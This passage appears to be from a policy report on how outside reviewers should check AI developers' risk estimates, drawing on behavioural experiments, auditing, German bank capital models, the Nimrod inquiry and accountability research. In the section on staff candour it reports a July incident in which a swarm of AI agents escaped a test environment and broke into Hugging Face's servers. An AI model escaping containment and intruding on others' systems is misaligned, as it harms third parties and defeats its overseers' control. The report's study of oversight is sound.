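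A more specific question can do better. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements were logically sound. Some had no help, some got an AI system's verdict with an explanation, and some got the explanation turned into a question. People who got questions spotted flawed statements better than people who got explanations, even though the explaining AI was always right. MIT Media Lab's description of the project, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions made people more eager to check other sources.

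This experiment is some of the best evidence that the form of a criticism matters. But people were judging statements they hadn't written, and the AI had already found the flaw and phrased its objection as a question. The experiment therefore supports a reviewer who finds a defect and asks about it more than one who hopes the developer will find it unaided.

Questions may be more effective in a company than they were in these experiments, because someone who writes an argument about a logic problem has nothing new to consult, whereas Anthropic could check its training records. A question that sends a developer to its records may work much better than one that asks it to reconsider its reasoning, but none of these experiments compared the two.

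### Explaining how something works

It may be better to ask people how something works than why they believe in it. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) proposed that people hold strong views on complex policies partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. In the first experiment, 198 people rated their understanding of policies such as a flat tax or a carbon trading system, then explained step by step how two of them would work.

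Participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Their positions also became more moderate. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after, the average distance from the neutral midpoint shrank from 1.41 to 1.28 points, out of a possible 3. In a second experiment, with 112 people, positions became more moderate after people explained how a policy worked, but not after they listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it.

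The main result has not held up. Had it done so, the lesson for a reviewer would have been to ask the developer to trace how its safeguards would stop an attack, rather than why it considers them adequate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and a third experiment on donations to political groups once, with 343. People again reported less understanding after they tried to explain a policy, but their positions didn't become more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio did confirm an older finding that people become more convinced of a belief after justifying it.

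A larger study by Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, also failed to reproduce the effect. They concluded that positions were, if anything, more extreme when people spelled out what they understood (quoted in FORRT's replication database, under *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*).

So questioning can make people realize they understand less than they thought without changing their minds. A developer might admit that it can't explain how its monitoring would catch a careful saboteur, yet leave its risk estimate at 2%. That admission still has some value if the reviewer can publish it or withhold approval because of it. A reviewer who can do neither would have to rely on the developer changing its mind, and the replications give little reason to expect that.

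However, political positions are an imperfect stand-in for risk estimates. Many rest on values, which a person can keep without understanding how a policy works, while a risk estimate should follow from the evidence. An extreme position may also be correct, so these experiments measured changes in belief, not accuracy.

### How people judge arguments they think are their own

In both experiments, Trouche and colleagues also used a deception that tests the second premise more directly. After participants had answered the logic problems and written their arguments, they saw each problem again, along with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from "another participant". On one problem, the researchers switched the two, presenting an answer the participant had never given as the participant's own, and the participant's real answer and argument as someone else's.

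About half of the participants later said they had noticed a switch (53% of 237 in the first experiment and 46% of 174 in the second). The results below exclude them.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |
| Right answers before the switch | 41% | 43% |
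| Right answers after the switch | 62% | 64% |

People had written these arguments minutes earlier and found them good enough. When they thought the arguments were a stranger's, they rejected more than half and were better at telling the bad ones from the good.

This counts against the ownership argument. If people are lenient toward their own reasoning, an outsider should find more of the faults in a developer's risk case than the developer would, and a question that sends the developer back to its own argument may produce only a better-written defense.

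The same results also give a reason to prefer questions. More than 40% of the people who had originally been right rejected their own sound argument because they thought it came from someone else. They kept a wrong answer they had never given, apparently because they believed it was theirs. A developer may likewise reject a reviewer's sound objection that it would have accepted had it thought of the point itself. People seem to defend whatever they regard as theirs, whether it is a correction or the original mistake.

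People can also be wrong about which views are their own. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers secretly reversed people's written answers to moral questions. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. That supports judging a company's ownership of a view by its next risk case rather than by what its staff say.

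But the switch changed two things at once, because participants thought both that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves held a different answer. Trouche and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to disagreement, arguing that people check an argument carefully when they don't already accept its conclusion. If they are right, a colleague who wants the same launch would be nearly as lenient as the person who wrote the risk case, so an internal critic should be someone who doubts the conclusion. People who had answered correctly were also more likely to notice the switch, so the results come disproportionately from people who had been wrong.

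A reviewer might get some of the benefit without deceiving anyone, by asking whether the developer would accept the same argument from a competitor. This question resembles the one that worked for Lord and colleagues, but it would need testing on people with a product to sell.

### How much control people want

People may not need to find a correction themselves to accept it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' results on a mathematics test, using either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts, and in a separate study they replaced the model with another person.

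| Source of the forecasts | Changes allowed | Share who chose to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model (288 people in the study) | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Model (816 people in the study) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Another person | None | 21% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 41% |

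People were much more willing to accept an outside model's forecast when they had a little control over it, and giving them more control made almost no further difference. Accepting the forecast also made them more accurate, because the model forecast better than they did.

In a third study, with 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to testing overriding. Half of the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten students. The others could adjust the forecasts, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. Everyone then saw how well the forecasts had done and chose a method for forecasting ten more students. Those who couldn't adjust the forecasts were less satisfied, and only 12% chose to rely on the model alone for the next ten, compared with 30% of those who could.

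That looks like a drawback of imposing a judgment, but Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that something else may have contributed to the difference: people with no say had made no forecasts of their own, so they never saw how bad theirs would have been. Having to use the model also had not turned many people against it, since more than 80% of people in every group went on using it in some form. In the first round, the unchanged forecasts were significantly more accurate than the ones people had adjusted freely.

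In the running example, a regulator could impose the reviewer's 10% and let the developer adjust it by up to two percentage points. The lowest figure the developer could choose would be 8%, and it would still have to act. If it could adjust by six points, it could choose 4% and release its AI model. Participants in the experiment had no threshold to stay under. They also had a track record for the model they were using and a financial reason to be accurate, and a developer may have neither.

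Other evidence suggests that people like to keep control of a decision. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, asked people to react to different kinds of advice in hypothetical situations. People generally responded well to information about their options, which left the choice to them. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have made better decisions with information than with a recommendation.

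### Questions compared with arguments

AI chatbots have made it easier to compare questions with direct argument, because one system can deliver both to thousands of people. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) and on teachers expressing political views in schools (1,819 people). Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued its case or conducted a "motivational interview", offering no arguments and trying to draw out people's own reasons for changing their minds.

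The researchers had predicted that the interview would work best, much as the ownership argument implies, but it was often the weakest treatment. Most treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, whereas the interview had no clear effect on views about immigration. A single generic message did about as well as a conversation full of arguments.

The AI was steering people toward a conclusion it had from the start, so its questions in these interviews weren't real ones. Neither policy debate has a correct answer, so a smaller change in attitude isn't necessarily a worse result. Newer models might also conduct better interviews than GPT-4 did in May 2024. Still, if people were especially ready to trust reasons they had produced themselves, the interview should have had an advantage, and none appeared.

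The results were more favorable in *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two experiments with 5,000 participants. An AI held "Socratic" dialogues in which it prompted people to argue for their views on issues such as abortion and gun regulation. People with extreme positions moderated their views more than people whose grammar an AI had merely corrected. In the first experiment, the dialogue also worked better than reflective writing. An analysis of the conversations suggested that people had considered other perspectives more, but did not suggest that their arguments had improved.

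The effects were concentrated among people who were not very confident at the start, and a company that has just published its risk report may be more confident than they were. The experiments show that a dialogue can do more than writing alone, but not that it does more than advice, because none of the comparison groups received recommendations. Fischer et al. (2026), in a workshop paper on AI that asks questions, still consider its use in decision-making relatively underexplored.

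### Whether self-made corrections last

The third premise has been tested the least. In *Beyond argumentation*, the changes only partly persisted after a month and hardly spread to issues that people hadn't discussed with the AI. People also felt equally in control of their views whichever treatment they had received. The ownership argument predicts better results than these. But political opinions may be a poor guide to how companies behave, since a company can write a correction into its procedures instead of relying on anyone's memory.

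No published experiment appears to have directly compared questioning people with overriding them. Dietvorst and colleagues imposed forecasts on some participants but didn't question the other participants. Argyle and colleagues compared questions with arguments, but everyone could ignore both.

To test whether questions lead people to correct themselves, researchers could give teams a risk case with planted errors and pay them more if they could justify a release. A reviewer would ask some teams real questions, give others objections phrased as questions, and replace the estimates of the rest. Every team would then write a second risk case without a reviewer, and the researchers would count how many of the original errors each group repeated. The overridden teams would need to see the reviewer's reasons as well as the new estimate. Otherwise, the questioned teams might do better only because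 they had learned more.

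## What each kind of review fails to see

An experiment with planted errors would also show which mistakes each kind of review misses. Nobody appears to have run one on AI risk cases, so the best evidence comes from auditing, banking and military aviation, where outsiders have reviewed companies' claims for much longer. Companies in these fields had money at stake, so they resemble AI developers more than students guessing dates do. But auditors and bank supervisors mostly deal with events that happen often enough to count, such as unpaid loans.

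A reviewer who questions a developer starts from the developer's choices about which harms to consider, how to define them and what evidence to present. The reviewer can easily miss whatever the risk case leaves out and anything the staff know but don't mention. A reviewer who starts from scratch can set those choices aside but usually knows less about the system. If one reviewer judges every developer, its mistakes affect all of them.

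### Auditors who checked the company's numbers

Auditors often review estimates that a company has a reason to skew, such as how much of its lending won't be repaid. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies, and its standard *AS 2501* allows them three approaches, alone or in combination.

| Approach | What the auditor does | Closest equivalent in AI |
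|---|---|---|
| Test the company's process | Evaluates the company's methods, data and significant assumptions | METR's questions about Anthropic's sabotage reports |
| Develop an independent expectation | Makes a separate estimate and compares it with the company's | METR's November estimate of research speed at Anthropic |
| Evaluate later events | Checks the estimate against what happened afterward | METR's use of Claude Opus 4.6's record after release |

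An auditor's independent expectation may be only partly independent. The auditor has to supply only some of the methods, data and assumptions itself, and can take the rest from the company if it tests them first. METR's November estimate was mixed in this way and relied mostly on Anthropic's data.

In practice, auditors mostly check the company's work. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they handled complex estimates such as fair values. The auditors overwhelmingly tested management's estimate one element at a time and seldom analyzed it as a whole. They described failing to notice when an estimate conflicted with other company data or with outside conditions. They also relied too much on specialists to identify and challenge the critical assumptions.

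Suppose a retailer values its shops on the assumption that sales will grow by 6% a year. An auditor can trace the 6% to a plan the board approved, redo the arithmetic and ask a specialist to approve the interest rate. None of these checks would reveal that the retailer's property department is preparing to close a third of the shops. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI risk case could confirm that a model failed a hacking test without learning that the developer's security team had caught the same model breaking into a server.

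Griffith and colleagues don't think the auditors were acting in bad faith. Auditing standards and firms' own policies emphasized verifying management's model, and firms split the relevant knowledge between auditors and specialists. Regulators' inspections then reinforced the habit of verifying the model. The study relies on interviews, so it can't measure how often a bad estimate got through.

The PCAOB has since tried to make auditors more skeptical. Its revised standard uses words such as "evaluate" and "compare" in place of "corroborate", according to the notice on govinfo. But PCAOB staff reported in *Audit Focus* (2025) that they were still finding deficiencies. Some firms that audit smaller companies had tested important assumptions only by asking about them or by repeating the company's calculations. The staff also warned that auditors may anchor on management's estimate, which is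 a reason for reviewers to form their own view before they see the developer's number.

In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) tested a way of changing how auditors think about evidence, and found that it helped them use contradictory information from different parts of the audit and identify unreasonable estimates. Further analysis suggested that the auditors were thinking differently, not just working harder. So part of what reviewers miss seems to come from how they approach a case, and they could correct that without producing their own estimate.

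### Banks that understated their own risks

German banking provides stronger evidence, because researchers could compare what banks predicted with what happened. Under international rules that took effect in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. In this report's terms, supervisors questioned the banks' models and could refuse to approve them.

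*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose to have their capital requirements depend on their own estimates of default risk. The banks moved their loans to this approach in stages, so for several years each bank had some loans under it and some that were not. The banks estimated default risk for both.

| Business loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected the capital requirement | Estimate did not affect it |
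|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks were too optimistic only where it saved them money. Differences between the firms they lent to don't explain this, because when two banks lent to the same firm in the same year, the predicted default rate was 22% to 29% lower if it affected the capital requirement. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the reported estimates for the unsecured part of these loans would have raised the banks' required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

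Supervisors who looked only at the models could easily have missed the bias. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall default rate. Banks also didn't suddenly cut their estimates for existing borrowers after a model was approved. The bias was larger for loans issued in the year after the reform than in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavorable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers. A supervisor who examined only the equations would not notice if loan officers had left this information out.

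The banks with the most to gain from understating risk understated it the most. Banks with less capital reported lower default risks than better-capitalized banks did, even for the same firm in the same year. The gap was larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Behn and colleagues accept that other interpretations are possible and don't accuse the banks of outright fraud, but the pattern is hard to explain as honest error.

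An independent estimate might discourage banks from understating risk even if nobody makes them use it. Behn and colleagues found weaker results among firms with a credit rating from an outside agency. They suggest that banks were reluctant to understate a risk that supervisors could compare with an outside figure. Only about 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, so this is only weak evidence.

An AI developer has a similar reason to keep its estimate below the level that would delay a launch, but outsiders can't check that estimate in the same way. The German banks predicted a default rate of 0.06% for the loans they considered safest, and the actual rate was 0.53%. Among a thousand such loans, about five would default when the bank had predicted fewer than one, so outsiders could eventually see the error. A developer releases a few models a year and hopes never to see a catastrophe, so it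 could understate the risk just as badly for many years without anyone being able to tell from its record.

More thorough questioning can find understated risks. Supervisors conducted 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings, according to *ECB's large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks' internal models* (European Central Bank, 2021). Banks had to fix the problems by set deadlines but could keep their own models. The corrections raised risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs, by about €275 billion, or 12%.

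The European Central Bank was announcing the results of its own project and didn't compare the corrected models with later defaults, so we don't know how much bias remained. But the supervisors got banks to recognize a lot of extra risk without replacing their models, so the German results don't show that questioning has to fail. The supervisors had on-site access and binding deadlines. The project began in 2016, and an AI developer might release several generations of models in the time it took.

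### A safety case that missed the danger

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, said in a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017) that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic protection.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with another defense company, QinetiQ, as independent advisor. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the case had been the best chance to find serious design flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

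Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes how the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and treated the case as a box to tick. A team that expects to confirm an aircraft's safety has little reason to look for hazards such as fuel near hot pipes.

The Nimrod accident doesn't show what careful questioning misses, because nobody seems to have questioned the safety case properly. The inquiry found that QinetiQ, the independent advisor, had not read BAE Systems' reports. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the officer who signed off the case hadn't checked it carefully either. A competent reviewer might have found the danger by asking about it. The accident does show how little an independent advisor's name on a safety case can mean, so it is useful that METR reports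 what it read, asked and could not verify. Readers can then at least see what the review involved.

A warning had also come from outside the safety case when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. The inquiry thought it should have been heeded. Reviewers of AI risk cases could ask whether a developer's case explains past incidents, at that company or elsewhere. An incident is evidence the developer didn't choose, so it can expose a gap even when every claim in the written case looks sound.

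### When staff may not speak freely

Even a careful questioner depends on employees who will answer candidly. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, but did not describe the violations. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

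The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company's stated reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also describes the dispute as one about how staff may work with outside evaluators.

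These accounts don't specify what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have enforced a reasonable rule, since developers hold information that could help attackers or competitors, and reviewers can usually get it through an agreed channel. But other employees can't easily tell what they may share either, and their safest response is to tell reviewers less. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Chan reports that they also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

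Nobody has measured such an effect, but even a modest one could matter. Suppose fear halved the share of knowledgeable employees who would reveal a false answer, from one in five to one in ten. The chance that ten randomly chosen interviewees would all fail to reveal it would rise from about 11% to about 35%, and the reviewer would see ten reassuring interviews either way.

A reviewer that forms an independent judgment is less exposed to this problem because it can test a model or search records without asking anyone's opinion. But METR's November assessment also drew on interviews, and a developer that discourages its staff from talking may restrict access to its models too. Employees often know which records are worth searching.

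### When one reviewer's model applies to everyone

The US Federal Reserve avoids the German problem by running its own models. In its regular stress tests, it uses data from each large bank to project how much that bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The results help determine how much capital the bank must hold, whatever the bank's own models predict, so this is overriding in the strict sense. The tests apply to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

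A bank can't lower this requirement by making its own forecast more optimistic, but a mistake in the Federal Reserve's models could affect every large bank at once.

The accuracy of those models is hard to judge because the recession they assume usually doesn't happen. A better test comes from an older US regulator that used its own model to set capital requirements for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force and assumed too mild a fall in house prices. As a result, the model seriously underpredicted both companies' losses in the housing bust, and the government took control of them in 2008. The regulator badly misjudged the risk even though it had no commercial interest in understating it.

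The Federal Reserve has acknowledged weaknesses in its current models. A staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed changes to address how sensitive its revenue projections are to a bank's recent performance. In a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the industry goes further and blames flawed and secretive models for needless swings in capital requirements and more expensive credit. The statement comes from the side that sued the Federal Reserve over the tests in December 2024 and wants lower requirements, so it is weak evidence that the models are too strict.

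Another criticism is that banks may converge on the regulator's model. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned in 2013 that banks might copy the Fed's models if it published them in full, creating a "model monoculture" with a single common weakness. Banks would also have a reason to buy whatever assets the model wrongly treated as safe. If every bank used the same model, nobody would have a different one that might reveal the mistake. This worry is plausible, but it is based on banks' incentives rather than on measurements of how similar their models have become.

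In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on its stress-test models and proposed disclosing them regularly. According to the staff memo, the disclosures would generally include each model's equations, coefficients, assumptions, limitations and alternatives. Hintze (2026), in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*, notes that the biggest banks had long wanted this. While it collected comments, the Federal Reserve kept the 2025 models for the 2026 test, with a few exceptions. It also kept banks' existing stress capital buffers, the extra capital that the tests require, through 2027. New requirements may then come from models that reflect the comments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

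An AI regulator would face the same choice. If it published its tests, outside scientists could find the faults in them, but developers could train their models to pass. If it kept the tests secret, a fault might go uncorrected for years.

Whether a shared mistake is worse than separate ones depends on how the harm happens. Suppose five developers each independently have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability in their own model. On average one of them misses it. The chance that at least one does is 67%, and the chance that all five do is about 0.03%. Now suppose a single reviewer decides for all five and has a 10% chance of missing the ability in all five models. The chance of at least one miss falls to 10%, but the chance of five misses rises to 10%.

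Shared errors are especially dangerous in banking because the system can often survive one failed bank but not the failure of every large bank together. For a harm that one unsafe model is enough to cause, such as help with a biological weapon, the single reviewer in this example is much safer. The single reviewer would be worse if society depended on some developers staying cautious, for instance to supply trustworthy AI systems for defending against a dangerous one.

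The example also makes five separate judgments look better than they probably are. The 45 German banks had many different models, but on average they erred in the same direction because they had the same incentive. AI developers share an incentive to launch and often use similar tests, so their mistakes could be strongly correlated even without a common reviewer.

### Which errors each kind of review is likelier to catch

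In AI, a questioner's blind spot is clearest when a risk case covers only some routes to harm. A good questioner can notice some of what the case leaves out, as Barrett and colleagues did with Google DeepMind's, but has to look for it deliberately.

An outside tester may give a model poor tools or too few attempts and wrongly conclude that it can't do something, when one of the developer's engineers would have spotted the problem in minutes. The tester may also overestimate a danger because they don't know about a safeguard. If both sides rely on the same faulty data, neither review is likely to reveal the error, so the second estimate is less valuable.

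The ratings in the table are judgments about the evidence so far, and none of that evidence is strong for AI specifically.

| Error | Review likelier to catch it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The case leaves out a route to harm | Independent judgment | Moderate. Auditors describe the blind spot in interviews, but Barrett and colleagues found such a gap by questioning |
| A test, survey or calculation in the case is faulty | Questioning | Moderate. METR's reviews contain several documented examples, all from developers that cooperated |
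| An assumption is false, and the developer's records show it | Questioning, if staff answer candidly | Weak. The main example is Anthropic's correction about training pressure |
| Staff hide a problem or don't know about it | Independent judgment, if the reviewer can run its own tests | Weak to moderate. Outside testers found new weaknesses in monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The estimate conflicts with evidence elsewhere in the company | Either, if the reviewer looks beyond the written case | Moderate for auditing, where a change of approach helped. Untested for AI |
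| The developer shades its estimates to avoid a cost | Independent judgment, especially with a record of outcomes | Strong that banks did this under supervision, but weak that an outside estimate prevents it. European supervisors also found understated risk by questioning |
| The outside reviewer misunderstands the system | Questioning, because the developer can explain how the system works | Weak. This follows mainly from developers' better access |
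| One reviewer's model is wrong for every company | Questioning, with companies' own models as a comparison | Moderate. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show the danger, but not that questioning would have prevented it |
| The developer and reviewer rely on the same bad data | Neither, unless someone collects new data | Strong as mathematics. Nobody knows how common the problem is in AI |

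## Who answers for the decision

Some errors will get past any reviewer. If a developer releases a model because it puts the risk at 2%, and the harm then happens, people will ask who had to give reasons for the release, who takes the blame or pays for the damage, and whether anyone could have checked the reviewer's work. The answers may involve different parties. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, Anthropic gave the reasons for its judgment and would presumably have taken most of the blame for a disaster. Outsiders could check only the reasoning that METR could publish without revealing Anthropic's secrets.

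### How having to give reasons changes people's thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves. They found that accountability makes people more thorough and self-critical only if they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how people reach a judgment than about what they conclude, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

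Under other conditions, accountability may do nothing or make judgment worse. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarizes Tetlock's earlier findings. People who knew the audience's view moved toward it and sometimes rationalized a decision they had already made, while people who didn't know it thought in more vigilant and complex ways. If you know what your boss wants to hear, the easiest way to avoid criticism is to agree, and if you have already taken a position, it is to defend that position. Someone with no position to defend and no idea what the audience wants has to prepare for objections from every side.

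A reviewer should therefore tell developers early that they will have to give reasons for their decisions. Anthropic had already released the models in both of METR's sabotage reviews, so it had a launch to defend as well as a report. The review itself can start later. If a company knows at the start of training that it will have to explain itself to an outsider before launch, it has months to look for weaknesses in its own case.

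The findings also suggest that a reviewer that thinks the risk is 10% should keep this to itself at first. A developer that hears the number may raise its estimate from 2% to 6% to please the reviewer, and the reviewer then can't tell whether the developer has learned anything. But if the reviewer waits until the developer publishes 2%, the developer has a public number to defend. The reviewer could instead ask privately for the developer's reasons and a provisional estimate, then give its own view before either side publishes. Even then, the developer can probably guess that an organization that exists to warn about AI risk will lean toward a higher number.

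Researchers have found exceptions to Lerner and Tetlock's pattern. The title of a later paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, gives its result. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

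An AI company's safety staff answer to their managers every day and to an outside reviewer perhaps twice a year. If the staff know that their managers want to launch, they are already answering to an audience with a known view before the reviewer arrives, and the reviewer's questions may not do much to offset that. The advertising experiment was only a simulation, but it resembles a company's situation more closely than an experiment in which a student has to explain an answer to a stranger.

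### Answering for the process or for the result

People can be accountable for how they reach a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it turns out to be right (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes that most real systems mix the two. Courts lean toward process when they examine business decisions, asking whether managers were well informed, acted in good faith and served the company's interests. A developer therefore has a legal reason to document a careful process, whatever risk it estimates.

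Early experiments mostly favored process accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) cites Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) among the studies that found drawbacks to outcome accountability, in this case less complex thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but doesn't tell the player how to do it. But *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three studies that process accountability had an advantage only for simpler tasks. The advantage disappeared when people had to interpret several pieces of information in combination, which assessing an AI model's risk also requires.

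Chang and colleagues ran a much longer test. For about ten months in 2014 and 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers told one group that only accuracy would count, scored a second group on process alone, and scored a third on both. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of each person's written explanations, and half came from signs of effort, such as how often the person updated forecasts and how many news links they opened.

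The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast. Scores run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are certain and always wrong. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to earn the same score.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the correct answer |
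|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| Process and outcome | 0.30 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |

The differences are modest, but the gap between outcome and process accountability grew during the tournament. In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.41 against 0.28 for those accountable for outcomes (lower is better). That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the no-accountability group, which also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the group's worse score, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did about as well as trained ones.

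One clear advantage of process accountability was that people who answered for their process wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more. Chang and colleagues tested this by having other forecasters read the explanations, then checking whether they changed their own forecasts and became more accurate. Someone who has to defend their reasoning presumably writes it down in a form that others can use. If an AI developer had to defend its reasoning, its explanations could help other companies and independent scientists, the readers Cotra has in mind when she argues for publishing evidence about risk.

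These results don't mean that developers should answer only for outcomes. The forecasters learned the answers to about three of their questions a month, so they could see which methods worked. Developers get almost no such feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk. Chang and colleagues also tested only one version of process accountability, and a different scoring system might have done better. A reviewer who rewarded AI developers for signs of effort, such as the number of tests, might get more tests without better risk judgments.

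Developers could still answer for their predictions on smaller questions. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic predict more of its models' performance, to calibrate its expectations and reveal surprises. A developer might predict a new model's score on a hacking test, or how many monitoring failures it will find in the next six months. Outsiders could grade twenty such predictions within a year. A bad record would be a reason to doubt the developer's 2% estimate, though a good one wouldn't prove it right.

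### Sharing the blame

People may also seek advice to share responsibility for a decision. In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer considered this motive alongside two others, a reluctance to reject help and a wish to be more accurate. They found that when a judgment was more important, people relied more on advisors with more experience than themselves, which they interpreted as sharing responsibility. However, someone who only wanted to be right would do the same. The participants also didn't have to answer to investors or courts, so a company's wish to share the blame could be much stronger.

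Overriding could move all responsibility to the reviewer. If a regulator's risk estimate of 10% decides whether a developer may release a model, the developer's reasons for estimating 2% no longer matter. Its staff then have less reason to look for problems and may do only what the regulator requires. The developer can also tell from the regulator's earlier decisions what it wants, and Tetlock's findings suggest that a developer facing an audience with a known view will conform to that view. If the regulator approves a model that later causes harm, the developer can claim that it followed instructions. These effects would be harmful because the developer's own staff usually know the most about the model.

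The argument is plausible, but no experiment appears to have tested it on companies. Bernanke's similar worry, that banks would copy the Federal Reserve's models, was also a prediction rather than a finding.

A developer can also use a friendly reviewer's questions to avoid responsibility. It can say that independent experts examined its case for two months and agreed with the conclusion. A review METR published in May 2026 accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence, and a company that wanted to shift blame could quote only the agreement from a review like that. QinetiQ's name on the Nimrod safety case gave the same kind of empty reassurance. Such a developer may even prefer being questioned to being overridden, because it keeps control of the decision and can still blame someone else if things go wrong.

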